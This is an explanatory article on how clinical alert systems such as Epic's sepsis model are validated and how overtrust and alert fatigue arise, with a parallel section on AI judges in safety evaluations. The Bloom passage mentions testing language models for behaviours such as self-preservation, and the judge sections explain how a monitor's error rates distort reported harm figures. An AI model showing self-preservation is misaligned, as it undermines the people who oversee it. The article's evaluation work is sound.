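# Overtrust in clinical alerts and AI evaluation results, and how alert thresholds are validated

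## What automated alerts and AI judges do, and how their errors are counted

An automated alert in a hospital is a message that software raises when a patient's data meet a rule or a computed score passes a threshold. An AI judge is a language model, or a smaller trained classifier, that grades another model's output, for example as harmful or safe. Both assign a case a score or label and then either flag it or don't. People act on the result; for example, a nurse calls a doctor, or a developer publishes a safety figure. Both can err by flagging a harmless case or missing a harmful one. Overtrust means trusting these outputs more than their demonstrated accuracy in the setting where people use them justifies. To recognise overtrust, people need to know how often the output is right, which depends on the mix of cases as much as on the software.

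### From patient data to a nurse's decision

The National Early Warning Score, which British hospitals use to spot deteriorating patients, is simply the sum of points given for abnormal vital signs. The Royal College of Physicians' *NEWS thresholds and triggers* (2017) calls for an urgent response by a clinician or team competent in acute illness at a total of 5 or 6, and an urgent or emergency response that includes critical care skills at 7 or more.

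Other scores come from machine learning. COMPOSER is a neural network that predicts sepsis, a dysregulated response to infection. Sepsis kills about 11 million people a year, and treatment is more successful when doctors catch it early. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes how COMPOSER runs in two emergency departments at the University of California San Diego. Every hour, the software pulls each patient's laboratory results, vital signs, age, sex, existing illnesses and medications from the electronic record. The network then scores the patient's risk of developing sepsis within the next four hours, or marks the case "indeterminate" if the data are too unlike its training data. The team set the threshold to catch 80% of true cases.

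If a patient's score is above the threshold when a nurse opens the chart, an alert appears with the main reasons for the score. The nurse can answer that there is no sign of infection, that treatment or tests are already under way, or that she will notify the physician immediately. Her answer silences the alert for 8 to 12 hours. In the first five months the software raised about 235 alerts a month, or 1.65 per nurse. Nurses chose to notify the physician in over half of cases and closed the chart without answering in about 6%.

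Software alerts are distinct from device alarms, such as the beep of a bedside monitor when a heart rate drops. Xie, Liu and He (2026), in *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, separate the two because they come from different sources and call for different responses.

### From a test prompt to a safety figure

Bloom, an open-source tool from the AI developer Anthropic, follows the equivalent chain for an AI judge (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, *Bloom*, 2025). A researcher describes a behaviour to test for, such as self-preservation, and a language model invents scenarios likely to bring it out. The language model then plays the user and any software tools while the model under test responds. A judge model reads the transcript and scores how strongly the behaviour appears, from 1 to 10. A score of 7 or more counts as the behaviour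 being present, and the published chart shows the share of transcripts with such scores, called the "elicitation rate". The team generated three sets of 100 conversations for each of 16 models and four behaviours, and used Claude Opus 4.1 as the judge.

Many safety tests instead report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of harmful requests, for which the test records a harmful answer. When an AI judge labels the answers, its errors affect the attack success rate just as they affect an elicitation rate.

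### The reference standard

Counting errors requires a reference standard, which is an independent determination of the truth. COMPOSER's reference standard is a version of the international "Sepsis-3" definition. A patient counts as septic if clinicians ordered a blood culture and gave at least four days of intravenous antibiotics, and if a standard organ failure score rose by at least two points around the same time.

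A patient whose infection nobody suspected has no blood culture on record, so this standard counts him as a non-case even if he had sepsis. It also counts as false alarms some alerts that plainly deserved a doctor's attention. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) tested a successor to COMPOSER that also draws on clinical notes. Two clinicians reviewed 50 of its false positives, and both agreed that 31 of the patients had a suspected bacterial infection when the alert fired. These 31 do not become true cases, because a suspected infection is not sepsis and the reviewers were also authors on the study.

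The usual reference standard for AI judges is careful human labelling. Gupta and colleagues labelled 40 transcripts by hand to check their judge, and they acknowledge that the true rate of a given behaviour in the models under test is generally unknown.

### Four counts and the rates that come from them

Each case is either flagged or not, and its true status is either positive or negative, so it falls into one of the four cells of the confusion matrix. For example, a hypothetical hospital screens 10,000 patients, 3% of whom are true cases, using software with 60% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

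| | True case | Not a case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 (true positives) | 970 (false positives) | 1,150 |
| Not flagged | 120 (false negatives) | 8,730 (true negatives) | 8,850 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the software flags, here 180 of 300. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it doesn't flag, here 8,730 of 9,700. The false positive rate is one minus specificity, here 10%. All three are calculated within the columns of the table. Positive predictive value, or precision, is calculated within the top row. It is the share of flags that are true cases, here 180 of 1,150, or about 16%.

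People confuse the false positive rate, which is the share of cases without the condition that are flagged, with the share of flags that are wrong. In this hospital, the false positive rate is 10%, but 84% of the alerts are false.

Prevalence, the share of all cases examined that are true cases, connects the two:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

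Suppose the same software, with the same sensitivity and specificity, is used in a unit where 30% of patients are true cases. Of 10,000 patients, it flags 1,800 of the 3,000 cases and 700 of the 7,000 non-cases. Its positive predictive value rises to 72%, only because true cases are more common. The absence of an alert also becomes less reassuring. At 3% prevalence, 120 of the 8,850 unflagged patients (1.4%) are true cases, compared with 1,200 of 7,500 (16%) at 30% prevalence.

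The formula also shows that when cases are rare, improvement in positive predictive value has to come mainly from higher specificity. If the software in the first hospital caught every case, its positive predictive value would rise only to 24%, because the 970 false alerts would remain. Raising specificity from 90% to 99%, with sensitivity left at 60%, would bring it to 65%.

In research on other warning systems, Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) observed that even a very sensitive detector with a strict threshold tends to give mostly false warnings because the dangerous condition is so rare, and that operators therefore often respond slowly or not at all. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* makes the same argument about collision warnings in cars.

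COMPOSER is a real example of this shift. Among 1,746 emergency visits, about 17% of them septic, Shashikumar and colleagues found a sensitivity of 72.9% and a positive predictive value of 22.6%. Among only the patients whom clinicians already suspected of having an infection, sensitivity was similar, at 75%, but positive predictive value was 55.4%. Prevalence probably doesn't explain all of the difference, because non-septic patients with a suspected infection differ from other non-septic patients, so specificity may have changed too. Still, a positive predictive value can't be properly interpreted without knowing the population it came from, and this includes the 12% that the same paper cites for the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used commercial score.

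### What the same errors do to a reported total

A nurse meets alerts one at a time and can go and look at the patient. The reader of a safety evaluation usually sees only a total, so for that reader the question is how far the total is from the truth. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, set out the algebra for judges that mark answers correct or incorrect, and it carries over unchanged to harmful and safe:

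reported share = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true share + (1 − specificity)

Suppose the 10,000 cases are answers from a language model, 3% of them actually harmful, and the judge has the same 60% sensitivity and 90% specificity. It will flag 11.5% as harmful, almost four times the true share. For a model that gives harmful answers 30% of the time, it will flag 25%, which is too low. The two kinds of error cancel out when the true share is 20%, so the judge overstates harm below that level and understates it above. The second model gives harmful answers ten times as often as the first, but the published figures would show only about twice as many.

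Testers who know the judge's sensitivity and specificity can run the equation backwards, a correction that Lee and colleagues take from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on screening tests:

true share = (reported share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the figures above, this turns 11.5% back into 3%. When harm is rare, though, a small error in the estimated specificity can change the result a lot. If testers estimated the specificity at 92% when it was really 90%, they would get 6.7%, more than double the right answer. This is a good reason to follow the advice in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) that reports give estimates of the judge's sensitivity and specificity, with confidence intervals, and state whether the headline number is raw or corrected.

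### AUROC and calibration

Developers of clinical models often emphasize the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every possible threshold, so the area under it includes performance at many thresholds that no hospital would choose.

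COMPOSER has an excellent AUROC in emergency departments, between 0.938 and 0.945. At the threshold that gives 80% sensitivity, Boussina and colleagues put its positive predictive value at 20.1%, so about four in five alerts are false. Both results can be true because AUROC measures only how the scores are ordered. If an update halved every risk score, patients would keep the same ranks and the AUROC would not change, but at COMPOSER's threshold of 0.6 the software would never raise another alert. AUROC also does not depend on prevalence, because it is defined by comparing one case with one non-case.

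The halved scores would also be badly calibrated. A risk score is well calibrated if about 20 in 100 patients with a score of 20% turn out to be cases. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) recommends AUROC for measuring how well a model separates cases from non-cases, but advises evaluating calibration separately. To assess whether a model leads to better decisions, it recommends measures of performance at the thresholds clinicians would plausibly use.

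Rank-based checks of AI judges have the same limitation. Gupta and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.86 between their judge's scores and human scores. A judge that scored nearly every transcript two points lower than people do could match that correlation and still give a very different share of transcripts a 7 or above. Gupta and colleagues also sorted scores into low, medium and high bands, and found that the judge and humans agreed most consistently in the low and high bands.

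### Trust, reliance, and how a ward can have too much and too little

Human-factors researchers study how people use automated systems, which error rates don't measure. They studied pilots and plant operators long before they studied nurses. Parasuraman and Riley gave the field much of its vocabulary in 1997. They defined misuse as overreliance on automation, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions, and disuse as neglect of automation. They found that false alarms were a common cause of disuse, often because designers had balanced false alarms against misses without considering how rare the condition was. They defined abuse as designers and managers automating a job without considering the people who would still work alongside the machine.

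*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. Trust is the expectation that the automation will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is exposed to the consequences. It guides reliance but does not determine it, because workload, time pressure and effort also matter. An operator may trust a controller but have no time to switch it on, and a nurse may doubt an alert but message the physician anyway because it takes a few seconds. San Diego nurses passed on more than half of their alerts, when perhaps one in five was a true case. That does not show overtrust, because asking a doctor to take a second look can be a sensible response to a 20% chance of sepsis.

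Lee and See define overtrust as trust that exceeds what the system can do, distrust as trust that falls short of it, and calibrated trust as trust that matches it. Trust calibration is a property of people and is unrelated to whether a risk score of 20% means a 20% risk. Their example of overtrust is the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of distrust is some paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers that would have helped them.

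Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated cue instead of checking for oneself. It leads to commission errors, in which a person acts on a wrong alert, and omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because no alert appeared. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, measured both in 120 senior medical students who prescribed drugs on a simulated system. When the system failed to flag a dangerous prescription, students missed it in 77.8% of scenarios, compared with 49.1% when they had no alert system. When the system raised a false alert about a safe drug, they withheld the drug in 64.3% of scenarios. The researchers had told them that alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check. But they also overrode correct alerts, and so made the errors those alerts warned about, in 8.3% of scenarios.

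Alert fatigue is declining attention to alerts among people who receive many of little value. It can easily occur alongside overtrust in the same ward, or even in the same nurse. In the invented hospital, 970 of the 1,150 alerts are false, so staff learn to clear alerts quickly, including some of the 180 real ones. A nurse who thinks the software flags almost everyone may also put too much trust in the absence of an alert, and relax about the 8,850 patients without one, 120 of whom are true cases. A higher threshold would spare her many of the false alerts but would leave more true cases without an alert.

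## How a sepsis alert threshold performs in different hospitals

Epic Systems makes the electronic record software that more than half of US hospitals use. Since 2018 it has offered a sepsis score that runs inside the record, the Epic Sepsis Model. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it, and independent researchers have found that a score used as the alert threshold at one hospital can mean something different at another. The accuracy that researchers report for a single hospital can vary just as widely, depending on whether they count patients or alerts.

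### Version 1 at a threshold of 6

Version 1 is a logistic regression, a formula that converts a weighted sum of facts about the patient into a score, here from 0 to 100. Epic built and checked the model with data from 405,000 patient encounters, and the software recalculates the score every 15 minutes.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) examined scores from 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan's health system in 2018 and 2019, excluding units where staff were already receiving the alerts. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalizations. The score reached the alert threshold of 6 in 6,971 hospitalizations, of which 843 involved sepsis and 6,128 were false alerts. It stayed below 6 in the other 1,709 hospitalizations with sepsis.

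| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached 6 | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Score stayed below 6 | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

At a threshold of 6, sensitivity was 33%, specificity 83% and positive predictive value 12%. Sepsis occurred in 5.4% of patients whose score stayed below 6, compared with 6.6% of all patients, so clinicians could infer very little from the absence of an alert.

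Most of the 843 patients had received antibiotics in good time without any alert. The other 183 had not, so there were 38 alerts for each patient whose treatment an alert might have sped up. Clinicians who evaluated each patient only at the first alert would see about eight patients for every case of sepsis. But if they re-evaluated patients each time the score exceeded 6, looking for sepsis that would begin in the next four hours, they would need to evaluate 109 for every case, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

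In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Jercich reported Epic's reply that the Michigan configuration was hypothetical. Epic said the researchers had picked a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that attending physicians and nurses would need a higher one. It said each health system has to set its own thresholds, balancing missed cases against false alerts for each type of user. Epic also pointed to the same 183 patients, saying clinicians might otherwise have missed them.

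Epic was right that a threshold has to suit its users, and a higher one would certainly have reduced the number of false alerts from 6,128. But the model would still have missed at least the same two-thirds of septic patients, and probably more. The choice of threshold also doesn't explain the AUROC of 0.63, because AUROC is calculated across all possible thresholds. Jercich noted that 6, the threshold criticized as unreasonably low, was within Epic's own recommended range.

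Some hospitals did use a threshold of 6. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in Houston, where staff received live alerts at that threshold on Epic's recommendation. The alert appeared in 4.9% of visits, compared with 18% of hospitalizations at Michigan. It caught 14.7% of the sepsis that began within six hours, with a positive predictive value of 7.6%. Over the whole stay, these figures rose to about 41% and 31%, but half of the alerts for septic patients came after the sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

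### What counts as sepsis

Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for version 1, and part of the gap comes from the reference standard. Karandeep Singh, one of the study's leaders, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had counted patients as having sepsis if the hospital billed for it, although billing practice differs between hospitals and services. Epic had also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model trained on these labels learns to predict the sepsis that clinicians notice, at about the time they notice it.

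The Michigan team discarded scores from after the clinician intervened. It also used diagnosis codes, but accepted a code only if the patient had two signs of systemic inflammation and a failing organ within a six-hour period. Singh said that the two sides defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently, and did not accuse Epic of getting its own analysis wrong. He also said that billing codes alone were too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients.

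Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the sepsis definition in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. They ran version 2 of Epic's model on 198,494 encounters in the Mass General Brigham hospitals, hid the scores from clinicians, and compared the same scores with three standard definitions. The AUROC was 0.94 under the definition that US hospitals use for federal quality reporting, 0.89 under Sepsis-3 and 0.85 under the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's surveillance definition. The share of encounters that counted as septic ranged from 1.2% to 2.9%.

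Positive predictive value was highest under Sepsis-3, although AUROC was highest under a different definition. At thresholds that balanced sensitivity against specificity, 11.4% of flagged patients had sepsis under Sepsis-3, compared with 6.8% under the quality-reporting definition and 5.9% under the surveillance definition. Sepsis-3 counts the most patients as cases, which raises the positive predictive value. A hospital that compares a vendor's figure with its own must therefore first check that both used the same definition.

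### Version 2 in four health systems

Epic released version 2 in 2022. It replaces the single formula with many decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own past patients. By August 2025, according to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

Andrew Wong, who led the Michigan study, also led the largest test of the new version, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). It covered 227,091 encounters at the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University, Emory Healthcare in Georgia and MetroHealth in Cleveland. All four had first tuned the model on their own records. To compare the sites, the researchers found the score at each one that would catch 60% of septic patients.

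| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Score that gives 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| AUROC per encounter | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Specificity per encounter | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value per encounter | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Positive predictive value per prediction, next 4 hours | 2% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
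| Alerts to evaluate per case, next 4 hours | 69 | 60 | 24 | 43 |

Emory's threshold of 37 would have caught fewer than 60% of septic patients at Michigan. Using Michigan's threshold of 14 at Emory would have given staff many more false alerts. The scores are not probabilities, and each site had tuned its own copy of the model, so a score of 30 in Oregon may not indicate the same risk as a 30 in Cleveland.

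The ranking of the sites also depends on the measure. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC and specificity, but a smaller share of its flagged patients had sepsis than in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common. Emory had the second-highest AUROC but the shortest median warning, 1.9 hours before onset. Michigan had the lowest AUROC, but its median warning was 7.3 hours.

Version 2 was better than version 1 at every site and every threshold. At 60% sensitivity, version 1 had a positive predictive value of only 7% to 14% per encounter. Epic improved the model considerably, but the last two rows of the table show that the number of false alerts is still a serious problem.

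### Counting patients and counting predictions

The last two rows use a different unit of analysis. In an encounter-level analysis, researchers count each hospital stay once and check whether the score passed the threshold at any time before sepsis began. In a prediction-level analysis, they count every score and check whether sepsis began within a set time afterwards, here four hours. The median Michigan patient had 93 predictions per stay, so the two analyses can give very different results.

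With a four-hour limit, staff would have to evaluate 24 to 69 alerts to find one case. They would have to evaluate 21 to 35 with a 12-hour limit, and 4 to 8 if the limit were the whole stay. Wong and colleagues suggest that the whole-stay figure can help a hospital that wants to put patients on a watchlist. The shorter limits are more relevant to a nurse deciding whether to call a doctor now.

The review *Transforming sepsis management* points out that sepsis researchers normally publish encounter-level figures. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) calculated both encounter-level and prediction-level figures for the same patients in a preprint, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. They used 31,951 hospitalizations at the three hospitals of the Tufts Medicine system near Boston, where version 2 was running silently. The threshold was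 25, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation.

Per patient, the model had an AUROC of 0.86 and a sensitivity of 62%, with about six false alerts for each true one. Per prediction, the AUROC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one.

Two invented patients show how this happens. The first develops sepsis 30 hours after admission, and her score passes 25 at hours 4, 12 and 25. The second never develops sepsis, but his score passes 25 ten times during a three-day stay. The patient-level method uses the first patient's highest score in the eight hours before onset, so it counts her as a success because of the alert at hour 25 and ignores her two earlier alerts. It uses the second patient's highest score too, so his ten alerts count as one false positive. By this count, half of the flags are correct. But the staff received 13 alerts, and only the one at hour 25 came in the eight hours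 before sepsis.

Taking the highest score also inflates the AUROC. For patients with sepsis, the method uses the highest score from the eight hours before onset. Researchers can pick out those hours only because they know when the sepsis began, which nobody on the ward knows at the time. For patients without sepsis, the method uses the highest score of the whole stay. A longer period gives more chances for a false alarm, but at Tufts these patients stayed for a median of only 4.7 hours. At four scores an hour, that is about 19 scores, whereas an eight-hour window before sepsis can hold 32. The highest of 32 numbers tends to be larger than the highest of 19 even if all of them are random. Many of the patients with short stays probably also had minor complaints, and any reasonable model would score them low.

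### Why the Tufts figure is so low

Tufts's prediction-level AUROC of 0.62 is well below the 0.75 to 0.86 that the four health systems had over four hours. One possible reason is that Tufts used the general version of the model without local training. Dutta and colleagues trained their version locally and found a prediction-level AUROC of 0.84 over eight hours, the same period that Tuttle and colleagues used.

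Local training probably doesn't explain the whole difference, though, because the untrained model did about as well as the trained ones per patient. The method of averaging probably matters more. For each hour from the second after admission, Tuttle and colleagues took each patient's highest score in the previous two hours, checked whether sepsis began in the next eight, and calculated an AUROC. They then averaged the hourly AUROCs, giving more weight to hours with more patients. This compares patients only with others who had been in the hospital for the same length of time. Wong and colleagues give one AUROC for predictions from all hours of the stay, so a septic patient's score at hour 3 can also be compared with a non-septic patient's score at hour 200.

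Those cross-hour comparisons are easy to win. Sepsis tends to begin early in a stay (at Tufts, 72% of cases began in the first 12 hours) and scores also run high early on. Suppose a useless model gives every patient 20 points on the first day and 5 points afterwards. If 70% of the predictions that precede sepsis come from the first day, but only 30% of the others do, then pooling all the predictions gives an AUROC of 0.70:

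(0.7 × 0.7) + ½ × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7) = 0.70

The first term is the chance that the septic patient's prediction comes from the first day and the other patient's from later, in which case the septic patient scores higher. The second term gives half credit for ties. Within any one hour the AUROC is 0.5, because the model doesn't distinguish between patients. The hourly average removes the advantage from timing, so it is a better guide to whether a nurse can use the score to choose between her current patients.

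Few patients develop sepsis in the later hours, so the hourly figures for that period are unstable, and Tuttle and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on the choice of time windows. I have more confidence in the positive predictive value, where the studies agree. It was about 4% per prediction at Tufts over 8 hours, and between 2% and 5% at the four health systems over 4 and 12 hours.

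### What muting can hide

A patient whose score stays above the threshold could set off an alert every 15 minutes, so hospitals commonly mute repeat alerts, as San Diego does with COMPOSER. When Tuttle and colleagues muted alerts for eight hours after every score of 25 or more, the prediction-level AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, close to chance.

Suppose a patient's score of 27 triggers an alert three hours after admission. The nurse finds nothing wrong, and the software mutes further alerts until hour 11. At hour 7 the score jumps to 60 as an infection takes hold, and at hour 12 the patient meets the definition of sepsis. The first alert came too early to be useful, and the muting that followed blocked an alert at hour 7, so the nurse gets one hour's warning instead of five.

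Tuttle and colleagues think this happens often, because patients who later develop sepsis tend to have early false alerts. Muting then has the greatest effect on the patients who most need a second alert.

The figure of 0.53 may overstate the harm from muting. The simulation muted repeat alerts after correct alerts as well as false ones. If the muted hours after a correct alert count as negative predictions, they look like misses even though the nurse has already been alerted. A nurse who has dismissed one alert may also watch the patient more closely. But muting can't make the remaining alerts more accurate. In the four health systems, muting repeats for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts, but the positive predictive value stayed low. Before a hospital adopts a muting rule, it should test the rule on its own stored scores and count the septic patients whose later alerts would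 have been muted.

### Patients, timing and missing tests

Some of the variation between hospitals comes from differences in their patients. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that version 1 of the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients. Very ill people often have abnormal vital signs and blood tests whether or not they are becoming septic, which makes it harder to identify those who are. Dutta and colleagues saw worse performance among sicker patients with version 2 in a single health system, where the prediction-level AUROC over eight hours was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

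The share of easy cases in the test data also affects measured performance. In the study's data, 68% of encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and almost none of these patients had sepsis. The AUROC per encounter was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients whom the hospital admitted from the emergency department. The best-balanced threshold was 9 for all encounters and 18 for those admissions. Even at 18, more than a third of these admitted patients would have triggered an alert.

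A single threshold can perform very differently across age groups within one hospital. At Tufts, a threshold of 25 caught 35% of sepsis cases in patients under 34, with a specificity of 99%. In patients over 69, it caught 67%, but specificity fell to 68%, so almost a third of the older patients without sepsis had a false alert.

Timing probably explains part of the difference between the four health systems. Patients who arrive with an infection are easier to identify than those who develop sepsis during a long and complicated stay. Sepsis began in the emergency department in 72% of cases at Emory and 60% at MetroHealth, compared with 39% at Michigan and 44% at Oregon, the two systems with the lower AUROCs.

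Epic advises hospitals to ignore its sepsis scores from the first hour if a complete blood count has not come back, because the scores are unreliable without it. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a result. This removed 30% of the septic patients at Michigan and 10% at Emory. If those patients count as missed, a threshold with 60% sensitivity in the study catches about 42% of all sepsis at Michigan and 54% at Emory. The difference depends partly on how quickly each hospital draws blood and runs the test, which tuning the model will not change.

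A vendor's performance figures may also fail to hold for conditions other than sepsis and for children. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) covers a vendor's model for children at two emergency departments. The model performed below the vendor's figures once the researchers accounted for the threshold in use and when alerts appeared.

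### Scores that rise after treatment begins

A sepsis score can look accurate because it reflects what clinicians are already doing. If a doctor suspects sepsis and orders a blood culture, a lactate test and antibiotics, a model that uses those orders will raise the patient's score, and the resulting alert may be correct but too late to help.

Kamran and colleagues (2024) tested version 1 for this problem in 77,000 adult inpatients at Michigan, almost 5% of whom had sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) explains that the model seemed accurate when the researchers included predictions made after tests or treatment. When they counted only predictions made before treatment, the AUROC dropped from 0.62 to 0.47, according to Dutta and colleagues' summary of the study. An AUROC of 0.47 is slightly worse than random scoring, so most of the model's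 limited accuracy seems to have come from the doctors' own suspicions.

Version 2 loses much less accuracy when later predictions are excluded. When Wong and colleagues moved the cut-off time back to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUROC fell only from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90. Dutta and colleagues found no fall under Sepsis-3 when they kept only predictions from before blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. Their conclusion that the model did not lose significant accuracy before clinicians recognised sepsis goes a little too far, because the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they kept only predictions from before the first lactate order.

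Live alerts can make a model look more accurate than it is. An alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and under Sepsis-3 those orders help determine whether the patient counts as septic. Wong and colleagues collected their data after the model had gone live, but they found that sepsis rates stayed close to historical levels and that the sites had replaced one version's alerts with the other's. The Tufts and Mass General Brigham results avoid this problem because nobody treating the patients saw the scores.

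### The pooled results, and how many hospitals check

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) combines 22 outside studies of Epic's prediction tools, covering 2.3 million patients at 34 sites. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* gives the sepsis model's pooled AUROC as 0.65, below the range Epic had reported. None of the tools had an average AUROC above 0.79.

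Epic replied that most of the studies tested first-generation models, and that the current sepsis model allows for local tuning and has since been independently tested at four health systems. That is a fair objection to using 0.65 as an estimate for version 2, because the researchers' search ended in August 2025, before the main studies of version 2 came out. But more than 100 organisations were still running version 1 that month, and the older evidence is relevant to them. The studies also differed so much in patients and methods that no hospital should expect to get the average result. Epic and its critics agree that each hospital should test the model on its own patients.

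In a 2023 American Hospital Association survey analyzed by Nong and colleagues (2025), 65% of hospitals reported using predictive models. Of those hospitals, only 61% said they had tested the models' accuracy on their own data, and 44% said they had tested them for bias, Healthcare Dive reported. Nearly four in five used models from the company that supplied their record software, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Local testing was more common at hospitals that built their own models, probably because building and testing models require much of the same expertise.

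A newer analysis by the US government's office for health information technology looks more encouraging (ASTP, 2025). It found that 71% of hospitals used predictive models in 2024. Of those hospitals, 82% had checked at least some of their models for accuracy, 71% had checked all or most, and 79% evaluated or monitored models after introducing them.

Most of the rise from 61% to 82% comes from a difference in counting, since ASTP's method puts the 2023 figure at 80%. The share of hospitals that checked all or most of their models did improve, from 63% to 71%. Another 15% of respondents in 2024 did not know whether their hospital had checked for accuracy, although the survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology. Only about half of hospitals replied. A hospital could also answer yes after calculating a single patient-level AUROC, like the 0.86 at Tufts,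 without counting how many alerts its nurses would have to look at for each case of sepsis.

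## How false alarms change the way clinicians respond

A nurse who has to check 24 or more alerts to find one case of sepsis may check the last less carefully than the first. This is called alert fatigue, and it has several possible causes that call for different remedies. Most of the evidence comes from drug alerts and reminders in electronic records and from alarms on bedside monitors, all of which are older than sepsis scores.

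### Learning, habituation and overload

If nearly every alert is false, clinicians learn that they can ignore alerts. They may respond to alerts about as often as the alerts are right, which psychologists call probability matching. In the hypothetical hospital with 1,150 alerts and 180 true positives, a nurse who did this would act on about 16% of alerts. If she picked them at random, she would act on only about 28 of the 180 true ones. She would do better if she could tell from the patient's condition which alerts needed a closer look.

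Habituation, or desensitisation, is a gradual loss of response to a message people have seen many times, and it could affect even an accurate alert. Overload is a shortage of time and attention. For example, a doctor with five messages on the screen may not have time to work out which one matters. A hospital could change how old alerts look or retire them if habituation is the main problem, but it needs to show fewer useless alerts if the main problem is overload.

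*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested these two explanations with the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. Between 2010 and mid-2013, the clinicians received almost 1.3 million reminders (for example, that a vaccine was due) and 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. They typically accepted about a fifth of the reminders.

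Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower acceptance rate among clinicians (14% instead of 20%, for example). Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient in the same year. The number of patients or visits made no difference, so a heavy workload does not seem to be the cause of the lower acceptance.

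These results are consistent with overload, but they come from comparing different clinicians, and some of the differences may have other causes. Acceptance of reminders nearly doubled with each additional drug alert per visit, whereas overload should have reduced it. Ancker and colleagues suggest that an unmeasured difference, such as how many drugs the patients take, might explain this. If so, unmeasured differences might also explain part of the 30% drop. They also cite a 2006 review by van der Sijs, Aarts, Vulto and Berg that found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians overrode.

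The evidence on habituation is more limited. Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders for at least six months each, and acceptance of only one fell from an early peak. That reminder was for flu vaccination, and patients who came in late in the season had probably been vaccinated elsewhere. Six reminders are too few to rule out habituation. In another study they cite, doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

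Repeated reminders are the most promising target. When clinicians had overridden the first reminder for a patient, they overrode 88% of its repeats that year, compared with 52% when they had accepted it. Many had presumably made up their minds the first time, and the repeat gave them no new information.

Clinicians also tend to quickly dismiss alerts that arrive at a bad time, even if the information is correct. A clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described opening a chart for a specific purpose and getting an alert to update the patient's resuscitation status, which was not a priority at that moment.

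### Compliance and reliance

Lee and See use "reliance" for any behaviour that depends on automation. Researchers who study warnings often divide this behaviour into compliance, which is acting when a warning sounds, and reliance in a narrower sense, which is relaxing when no warning sounds.

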